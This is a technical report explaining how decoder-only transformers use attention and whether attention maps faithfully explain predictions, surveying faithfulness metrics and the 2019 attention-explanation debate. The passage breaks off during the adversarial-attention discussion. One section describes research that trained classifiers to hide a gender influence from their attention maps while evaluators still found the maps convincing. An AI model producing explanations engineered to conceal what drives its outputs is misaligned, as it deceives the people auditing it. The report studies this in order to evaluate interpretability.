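# Whether attention from the last token explains a language model's predictions

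## How a language model predicts from its last position

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). In a chat assistant, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Most language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. When a transformer processes a token, its central operation, attention, takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and software can easily extract them and display them as shading over the text. The 2017 paper included such pictures and suggested that the design might also make models more interpretable.

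People now often use the attention weights of the last input token to explain why a model produced a particular word. They shade each input word by its weight and take heavy shading to mean that the answer depended on that word. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether the weights support this interpretation. Much of the argument depends on details of the computation, which are easiest to see by following a single prediction through the network.

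### From text to next-token scores

This report concerns decoder-only transformers. They omit the encoder, the half of the original transformer that processed the sentence to be translated, and generate text from left to right. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one such model in enough detail to serve as an example.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary (201,088 entries for gpt-oss-120b). The model then looks up each token's row in a learned table, the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, which for gpt-oss-120b is a list of 2,880 numbers. Some models add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text, while gpt-oss-120b encodes position later, during attention. In both cases, each position now has one vector, which we can call its state.

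The states then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. Each layer changes the state $x_n$ of position $n$ in two steps:

$$x_n' = x_n + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_n), \qquad x_n'' = x_n' + \mathrm{FFN}(x_n')$$

The attention block, Attn, computes a vector from this position and the earlier ones. The feed-forward network, FFN, uses only the state at this position, which it multiplies by one matrix, passes through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. A normalisation step, omitted from the formulas, rescales each block's input to keep the numbers in a stable range. Each block adds its output to the state, so at any depth the state equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

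Aboulalaâ writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) that attention is "the only operator mixing positions". The embedding, the normalisation and the feed-forward network treat each position separately, so earlier words can affect the state of the last position only through attention. This is true of standard transformers but only partly true of some recent models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys hybrid designs in which some layers replace attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the model updates token by token. These layers carry context to the last position without keeping a separate entry for each past token, so they produce no set of per-token weights to plot.

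Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight zero. The mask is needed because, during training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a known text in one pass. Aboulalaâ notes that without the mask, the model would "predict" a token by looking at it.

After the top layer, the model normalises the last position's state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one learned vector per vocabulary entry. This gives each candidate token a score, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a small example with the three-token context "refund order please", two-number states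 and four candidate tokens. The final state at the last position is (1.0, 0.5). The candidate "lookup_order" has the output vector (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three candidates have logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the four probabilities are about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. This calculation does not use the final states at "refund" and "order".

### One attention head

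An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Take one head in one layer, let $n$ be the last position, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ now stand for the normalised states that enter the block. In the arrangement that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, use for decoder-only models, the head computes

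$$q = x_n W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}}, \qquad o = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $q$ is the query, a vector that the head computes from the last position. Each position $j$, up to and including the last, has a key $k_j$ of the same length $d_k$ as the query, and a value $v_j$. The dot product $q \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point in similar directions, and scaling it gives $s_j$. The head multiplies each value by its attention weight $a_j$ and adds the results; the weights sum to 1. The output matrix $W_O$ then converts this sum into a vector $o$ of the same width as the residual stream, and the block adds the $o$ of every head to the state of the last position. The queries, keys and values change with the text, but all four matrices stay fixed after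 training.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues reason that if the components of the query and key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product would have variance $d_k$. With $d_k = 64$, as in gpt-oss-120b, unscaled scores would typically differ from zero by about 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight almost 3,000 times the other. The softmax would then tend to put nearly all the weight on one position, and its gradients would be too small for training to work well.

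Suppose the scaled scores for three positions are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The softmax exponentiates them to get 7.03, 1.99 and 1.00, then divides each by their sum, 10.02, to give weights of about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If the values at these positions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output matrix receives their weighted sum, (0.80, 0.30).

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would not change them. Raising one score also lowers the other weights. If the third score rose from 0 to 1.95, the weights would become 0.44, 0.12 and 0.44, and the first position would lose more than a third of its weight even though the query and its key had not changed. Every position that the mask leaves visible gets a weight above zero, because an exponential is always positive.

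Some models let the weights sum to less than 1. In gpt-oss, OpenAI adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so that a head can "pay no attention to any tokens". If that term were 1 in the example, the weights would be 0.64, 0.18 and 0.09, which sum to 0.91.

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's computation has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head moves information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves and in what form that information enters the residual stream. An attention map, which lays out the weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ over the text, shows the first part.

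### A new last position for every token

A language model computes a state at every position. In training it turns each of these states into logits, but to generate the next token it needs only the logits computed from the last position's final state. Earlier positions affect that state only through the keys and values they supply. People who want to explain a prediction therefore focus on the last position's attention weights, which are the proportions in which each layer mixes the values of all visible positions into the last position's state. Attention at earlier positions also affects the prediction in every layer except the top one, because it shapes the states from which later layers compute their keys and values.

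Each token the model produces is added to the text and becomes the new last position. Implementations store the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model typically computes queries only for the newest token at each step, as Lan, Xu and colleagues explain in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025). Each attention map therefore belongs to one generated token, and a 200-token answer has 200 successive sets of maps rather than a single map for the whole answer.

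It is easy to be off by one position when looking up the attention weights used for a prediction. If a model generates "Paris", the weights used to predict it are in the attention matrix row for the token just before "Paris", while the row labeled "Paris" is used to predict the token after it. For the first token of an answer, the relevant row is that of the last token in the prompt. In a chat model this is often a formatting token, since chat formats such as the one OpenAI trained gpt-oss on mark the boundaries between messages with special tokens.

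As the model generates its answer, part of the attention weight goes to the answer tokens it has already produced, so the weights in a picture that shades only the prompt add up to less than 1. Lan and colleagues handle this in their method by spreading the weight on earlier output tokens evenly over the input tokens, which is a convention and not something the network computes.

### How many maps there are

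Each head in each layer produces its own attention map, so the number of maps per generated token is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) lists the configuration of a small GPT-2 with 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 maps. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers of 64 heads, which gives 2,304 maps per token, or 460,800 over a 200-token answer. Groups of eight heads in that model share keys and values to save memory, but each head has its own query and so its own map.

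In many recent models, most of these attention maps cannot cover a long text, because most layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model in which 27 of 32 layers have a 128-token window. The model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) has three layers with a 2,048-token window before each layer that can attend to the whole text. Hybrid models have fewer maps because only some of their layers use ordinary attention. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, that keep ordinary attention in a quarter of their layers.

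| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Maps per generated token | Maps that reach the whole text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (small) | 12 | 12 | 144 | 144 |
| ZGCM-1 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 160 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 52 | 32 | 1,664 | 416 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 64 | 2,304 | 1,152 |
| Hybrid Qwen3, 36 layers | 36 | 32 | 288 | 288 |

Nobody can look at 2,304 pictures per token, so people usually average them. The average doesn't show which head gave which weight. Suppose one head puts 0.98 of its weight on the first of three positions and 0.01 on each of the others, while a second head puts 0.98 on the third and 0.01 on each of the others. Their mean is 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495, the same as if both heads had split their weight that way. This matters because each head has its own value and output matrices, so equal weights in two heads move different information. Vaswani and colleagues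 gave the transformer several heads because, they write, averaging in a single head inhibits the model from attending to different kinds of information at different positions.

Averaging across heads can also hide a large weight from a single head. If one head of 64 gives a position a weight of 0.90 and the others give it almost none, the layer's average is about 0.014. Attention windows further limit the average across layers. In ZGCM-1, a token 1,000 positions back can receive weight in only 5 of 32 layers, so its average over all layers cannot exceed 0.16, even if every head that can reach it puts all its weight there. Lan and colleagues avoid averaging across heads by taking the largest weight that any head gives a token in each layer, then combining the layers by multiplication. Their score reflects a large weight from a single head but doesn't identify the head.

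### What a map leaves out

Even the complete set of maps omits parts of the computation, starting with the values. Each weight is a single number that multiplies a value vector, so two positions with a weight of 0.20 each can contribute vectors that differ in direction and size. Newer designs add another step that the maps omit. In the windowed layers of ZGCM-1, for example, a learned gate rescales each component of a head's weighted sum before the output matrix is applied.

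Attention weights also don't show what the feed-forward networks do. In gpt-oss-120b, these networks hold 114.71 billion parameters and the attention blocks hold 0.96 billion. Each feed-forward block consists of 128 subnetworks, and the model runs only four of them for any given token, so it uses roughly 3.6 billion feed-forward parameters per token, close to four times the attention figure. Ferrando and colleagues describe an account of these blocks as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the state and the second adds a stored vector for each pattern found. At the last position, a feed-forward block runs after every attention step and changes the state without involving any other position.

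The last position's own embedding also contributes to the prediction through the residual stream, where it remains a term in the sum from the bottom up to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues call this the direct path and observe that, taken alone, it can express only which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The weight that a head gives to the last position is separate, because it scales a value inside that head, while the residual stream carries the embedding forward regardless of attention weights. If a text ends in "Barack", the embedding of "Barack" would still contribute to the logit of "Obama" even if every head put nearly all its weight on other words.

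## What it means for attention to explain a prediction

Someone who shades a text by attention weight and says that the shading explains the output could mean that people find the shading convincing, or that heavily shaded tokens influenced the output more than lightly shaded ones. They could also mean that the shading describes the mechanism that produced the output, or that it is the only correct account of the prediction. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true when another is false.

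In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process). They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

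Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help users do a task doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that shades random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with shaded content words, even though the shading has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

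Attention weights are never negative, so a large weight doesn't show whether a token made the output more or less likely. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation must correctly give the direction of a token's influence as well as its size, and that earlier tests of attention measured only the size.

The claim about mechanism is partly true by construction, because each head uses its attention weights to average the values. It is also incomplete, because the attention map omits the values and everything the feed-forward networks do.

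The most demanding claim is that attention gives the only correct account of a prediction. This claim became contested in 2019, when Jain and Wallace found that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) frames the problem in terms of counterfactuals, pointing out that if several sets of weights give the same prediction, we can't infer that different weights would have changed it.

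### A convincing map that hides an influence

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built a case in which attention can look plausible as an explanation without reflecting which words influence the prediction. They trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, and kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons so that gender words would help predict the profession. One classifier, a recurrent network that read the text in both directions and then applied a single attention layer, reached 96.4% accuracy, against 93.3% without the gender words. It put 50.3% of its attention weight on those words.

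They then added a penalty to the training objective:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - A)$$

Here $A$ is the total attention weight on gender words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when $A$ is zero and grows without limit as $A$ approaches 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight on gender words fell below 0.01% while accuracy stayed at 96.7%. In BERT, a transformer, the same method reduced the average weight on gender words from 13.9% to under 0.001% with no loss of accuracy.

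Three graduate students looked at attention maps from the recurrent classifiers, 50 examples per version. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary maps and none when they saw the manipulated ones. Yet they gave the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary maps.

The classifier did not need to attend to the gender words because its recurrent layers had already copied information from them into the states of neighbouring words. Pruthi and colleagues checked this on a related task, identifying gender from pronouns. After training, they set the attention weights on the pronouns to zero, and the recurrent model still classified over 99% of examples correctly. The accuracy of a model with no recurrent layers fell to about 50%.

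So the manipulated map was plausible but hid an influence. It was still accurate about one step of the mechanism, since the attention layer used those weights. The study is limited, though, because the panel had only three people, and an accuracy gap of about three points shows that gender mattered for some biographies but not that it mattered for each of the 50 the students saw.

Attention can look sensible and still mislead people about which words influenced a prediction, even when nobody intends to deceive. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) compares attention with and without explicit training on a corpus of opinions. Human evaluators found the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the untrained attention 87.9% of the time. But finding the most influential word took more attempts when words were checked in order of trained attention weight than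 when they were checked in random order. This is a warning for work such as *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025), which notes that several studies found raw attention weights implausible and proposes training them to look more like human reasoning.

### Influence and support

People also use "attribution" to mean support rather than influence. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it influenced the model to produce it. The paper is mainly about training data, but the same distinction applies to passages in a prompt.

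One of their examples is the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" with the answer "3,475 kilometers". If the prompt includes an encyclopedia passage with that figure, the passage supports the answer, but a model that learned the figure in training might give the same answer without it. The prompt might also say "Answer in kilometers". If deleting this instruction changes the answer to "2,159 miles", the instruction influenced the original answer without supporting it.

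Worledge and colleagues score support with a function that takes only an output and a source. One such function returns 1 if the output appears word for word in the source and 0 otherwise. The score would be the same for any model that gave that output, even one that was never given the source, whereas influence depends on the particular model. A reader who checks an attention map by looking for the answer in the shaded passage is therefore checking support, not influence.

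### Measuring influence by removal

Researchers often define a source as influencing an output if removing the source makes the output less likely. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses this definition to evaluate attribution methods and to train a predictor that estimates influence from attention weights.

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the generated text, and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the sources, which can be tokens, sentences or longer passages of the input. An attribution method $\tau$ gives each source a score $\tau_i$. A vector $v$ has a 0 for each source we remove and a 1 for each source we keep, and $f(v)$ is the model's probability of generating $Y$ from what remains.

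The top-k drop is the fall in log-probability when the experimenter removes the $k$ sources with the highest scores:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}(\tau) = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log f(v_{\text{top-}k})$$

Here $v_{\text{top-}k}$ is zero for those $k$ sources and one for the rest. A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. The experimenter draws $m$ random removal vectors, measures the probability of $Y$ under each, and compares these probabilities with the summed scores of the sources that remain:

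$$\text{LDS}(\tau) = \rho\Big(\big\{f(v^{(j)})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_i^{(j)}\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

The symbol $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists have the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

In a made-up example, a model reads a prompt with three sentences, A, B and C, and gives a certain answer with probability 0.80. An attention map scores the sentences 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and another method scores them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The probabilities of that answer after sentences are removed are as follows.

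| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Sum of attention scores | Sum of rival scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.68 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For $k = 1$, the attention map ranks B first, and removing B gives a drop of log(0.80/0.72), or about 0.11 in natural logarithms. The rival ranks A first, and removing A gives a drop of log(0.80/0.08), or about 2.30. For $k = 2$, A and B are both removed under either method, so both drops are log(0.80/0.04), or about 3.00, because the top-k drop ignores order within the top $k$. The LDS over these six removals still differs between the methods, at 0.54 for the attention map and 1 for the rival.

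Both measures give a degree rather than a yes or no, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view of faithfulness. They argue that every explanation loses information by simplifying, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

But both measures use only the model's inputs and outputs. A method could score perfectly on both by trying many removals and recording how the output changes. The measures therefore test whether a map ranks sources by their influence on the prediction, and a map can score well without describing how the model makes that prediction.

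### Objections to removal

Removing words can leave text unlike anything the model saw in training. If an experimenter deletes "not" and "the" from a sentence, the output may change because the sentence is broken, and the change is then weak evidence of how the model used those words in the original. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing whole sentences, which usually leaves grammatical text. They can also substitute other words, as the attribution method ReAGent does using a second language model, but this measures the effect of a replacement rather than an absence. Or they can compare each method with removing the same amount of text according to random scores. Broken text should then affect both results, though the inputs are still unnatural.

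Redundant sources can also make an explanation misleading. Suppose two passages contain the same fact, and the answer has probability 0.80 with both, 0.78 with either one and 0.05 with neither. Removing one passage lowers the log-probability by only 0.03, so both would appear unimportant in a test that removes one source at a time. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps rest on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently, which they do not endorse.

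The usual remedy is to remove sources in combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues train their predictor on removals that drop each source with probability one half, so two redundant passages disappear together in a quarter of cases. In the example, keeping a given passage raises the probability by 0.375 on average over the four combinations, so both passages get credit. A single score per passage still doesn't show how the passages interact. If the model needed both passages, giving a probability of 0.80 with both present and 0.05 otherwise, each would also average 0.375. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may seem a strong assumption, but respond that linear models often predict the effects of removal well in practice.

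The result also depends on how the experimenter removes a token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mask the token so that no head in any layer can attend to it. Setting the token's embedding to zero instead leaves its position in place, and that position still takes a share of attention and can pick up information from earlier positions.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, remove tokens by zeroing their embeddings and distinguish two ways of running the model. If the model recomputes its attention weights from the altered input, attention can move to other tokens, and the result shows what the model would do without the removed ones. If they hold the weights at their original values, the output changes mainly because the removed tokens no longer supply their content, so the result shows what that content contributed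 in the original run. Either can be a reasonable definition of influence, provided experimenters say which one they are using.

Researchers often don't say precisely enough what they are testing. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined any goal of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that no single test covers every aspect of faithfulness, and attribute the long dispute over attention partly to this ambiguity.

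### A bias in two removal metrics

Even with a fixed way of removing tokens, a metric can reward the wrong thing. Huang and Chan found such a bias in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two metrics that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 to avoid abruptly deleting all the top-ranked words. Both metrics treat an attribution score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS (normalised soft sufficiency) keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$, otherwise sets it to zero, and tests whether the highly scored tokens are enough to preserve the output. Soft-NC (normalised soft comprehensiveness) keeps each token with probability $1 - s_i$ and tests how much the output changes without the highly scored tokens.

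$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Each $D$ measures how much the change alters the model's next-token probabilities, using the Hellinger distance between the original and new distributions. $D_{\text{keep}}$ and $D_{\text{remove}}$ come from the two kinds of random removal, and $D_0$ comes from zeroing the whole input. Higher is better on both metrics.

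The expected number of tokens that Soft-NS keeps is the sum of the scores. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and another scores them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The ranking and proportions are the same, but the second method keeps 1.4 tokens on average instead of 0.7, and tends to get a higher Soft-NS because the model receives more of the input. In Soft-NC, larger scores remove more tokens, which also tends to raise the result.

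Huang and Chan demonstrated this on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17 and four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. The random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention and at most 0.089 for the gradient methods. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored higher, at 0.138. It combines attention with gradients and kept 62 words. On Soft-NC the random scores ranked in the middle, so the distortion was much more visible in Soft-NS.

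Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the input. It raises each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and input so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ changes scores of 0.64 and 0.04 to 0.8 and 0.2, which raises their average from 0.34 to 0.5 and keeps their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected metrics π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

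After the correction, random scores fell to last place on average π-Soft-NS in both main models, Llama and Mistral. They got 0.427 in one and 0.365 in the other, compared with 0.493 and 0.461 for raw attention from the last layer. No method was clearly best on this metric. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half the input. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the models need context or because the methods misorder the top words.

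Grad-ELLM had the highest average π-Soft-NC in both models, but Huang and Chan chose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model by using the same metrics they then reported. In one of the models, its lead also comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where values reached 2.4 while those on the other datasets stayed below 1. Averaged over the other four datasets, raw attention scores higher, at 0.567 compared with 0.550 for Grad-ELLM.

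Attention's results on the corrected metrics are mixed. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, raw attention had the best average π-Soft-NS of the eight methods tested and the second-best π-Soft-NC. On the two smaller models, several methods consistently outperformed it when Huang and Chan held the attention weights at their original values. They conclude that some words with large attention weights have little effect on the output.

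## The dispute over interchangeable attention weights

Well before testing today's large models, researchers had found that some words with high attention weights have little effect on the output. The dispute over what this means began in 2019 with much smaller networks, most of them text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded that attention weights largely do not show why a model made a prediction.

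Their main model had one attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once in each direction and produces a state $h_t$ for each word. Since the network reads the whole text, any state can carry information about any word. The attention layer gives each state a weight $a_t$, and the model predicts from the weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t\Big)$$

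Here $\theta$ contains learned parameters and $\sigma$ turns the resulting score into a probability. Jain and Wallace trained such models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a passage, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They made two arguments, each with two premises.

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters.
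2. The weights correlate only weakly with those measures.

And separately:

3. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, different weights should produce a different prediction.
4. Very different weights often produce nearly the same prediction.

### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures of a word's influence on the prediction. The gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly, which they computed with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They compared the rankings of words using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

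For the BiLSTM, the mean correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.47 means that attention and gradients ranked about 74% of word pairs in the same order, and 0.08 means 54%. A random ranking would agree on 50%. The mean correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately before the attention layer averaged the results, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the weaker correlations, because each of its states combines information from several words, while the attention map shows that state's weight over a single word.

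Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of Jain and Wallace's work convincing. Jain and Wallace themselves raised a possible objection, that a long review contains many irrelevant words and ranking them arbitrarily could lower the correlation. But this noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which on average was more than 0.2 higher than attention's correlation with either measure, except on the sentence-pair task. Jain and Wallace left open whether attention might still agree with the other measures about the few most important words.

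Later work questioned premise 1, that a faithful explanation must agree with these measures. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared explanation methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. According to the summary by Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, it concluded that agreement between methods should not be used as a test unless the right answer is known. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with gradients, which Jain and Wallace did not regard as ground truth either. It applies less to leave-one-out scores, which directly measure what happens when a word is missing. But like all removal tests, they have problems with broken text and redundant evidence.

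Lopardo and colleagues also worked out mathematically how several explanation methods behave on a classifier with one layer of multi-head attention, the kind used in transformers. The methods gave quite different results. In one review, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only the average and the maximum attention across heads ranked "popular" first. Only two methods, one of them LIME, showed that "questionable" counted against a positive verdict. LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.

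### Erasing weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked whether attention weights correctly rank the states that enter the attention layer. This is a weaker requirement than correctly ranking the original words. They erased a state by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1. For example, erasing the first of three states with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 leaves weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the other two. The models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of reviews. Some attended to words, and others attended to words within each sentence and then to whole sentences. Serrano and Smith erased states only in the final attention layer.

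Erasing the state with the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and in the exceptions the two weights tended to be close. But the effect was often tiny. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, neither erasure changed the model's decision in 84.2% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the dataset, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Serrano and Smith point out that redundancy probably explains part of this, since any one of several sentences in a question about sport may be enough to identify the topic.

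They therefore erased states cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. If another ranking changes the decision with fewer erasures, the decision depended on a smaller set of states than the attention ranking identified. They mainly compared attention with a ranking based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. In models with no encoder, where each state was a word's embedding, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

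Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. Their conclusion is more moderate than Jain and Wallace's, and I think it is better supported, because changing the decision with fewer erasures than the attention ranking requires is a direct counterexample to that ranking. Serrano and Smith doubted that the same test would suit a language model, where almost any change might alter the top choice among so many tokens. Tests that measure a fall in log-probability avoid this problem.

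### Different weights, same prediction

For their second argument, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had held a large weight.

Jain and Wallace gave the example of a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive and put heavy attention weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace also found a set of weights concentrated on "was" that produced the same 0.01 probability. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

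They found such alternatives by searching for the weights $a'$ that solve

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(a', a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(a') - \hat{y}(a)| \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they put no weight on the same position. Jain and Wallace set the limit $\epsilon$ on the change in the model's prediction to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where they measured the change over all possible answers. In practice, they searched for several alternative sets of weights at once and also pushed these apart from each other. For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum distance from the original ones, sometimes even when the original weights were concentrated on one word.

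Discharge summaries that the model classified as indicating diabetes were a clear exception, because changing the weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words were such strong evidence for diabetes that the prediction changed sharply when the model stopped attending to them.

In 2020, Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of other LSTM models and again saw little change in the outputs, according to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022). On several datasets, those models also gave a significant amount of attention to punctuation.

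### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected premise 3, that different weights should give a different prediction, because a prediction can have more than one explanation. For example, if a film review contains two damning sentences, a model might classify it as negative based on either one, so two attention maps that each highlight a different sentence could both be informative.

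The reply works less well for the review with "waste" and "was". The prediction may have several good explanations, but "was" is unlikely to be one of them, because the word is not evidence of a bad film. If attention weight on the state for "was" produces the same prediction, that state probably contains information from the surrounding words, and the attention map misleads readers about which word mattered.

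### Weights that a model could actually produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter also disputed what premise 4 shows. A model computes its weights with parameters trained with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights freely and separately for each text. An average IMDb film review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output number. The search's success is unsurprising and doesn't show that any model would produce those weights. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce them.

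To make a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions while attending differently. For each text they minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = |\hat{y}_{\text{adv}} - \hat{y}_{\text{base}}| - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(a_{\text{adv}} \,\|\, a_{\text{base}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) grows as the adversary's weights move away from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards this. The adversary had to use one set of parameters for all texts, which made it harder to find extreme alternatives. For a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", a search without this constraint moved all the weight to one word, while the trained adversary still spread substantial weight over several.

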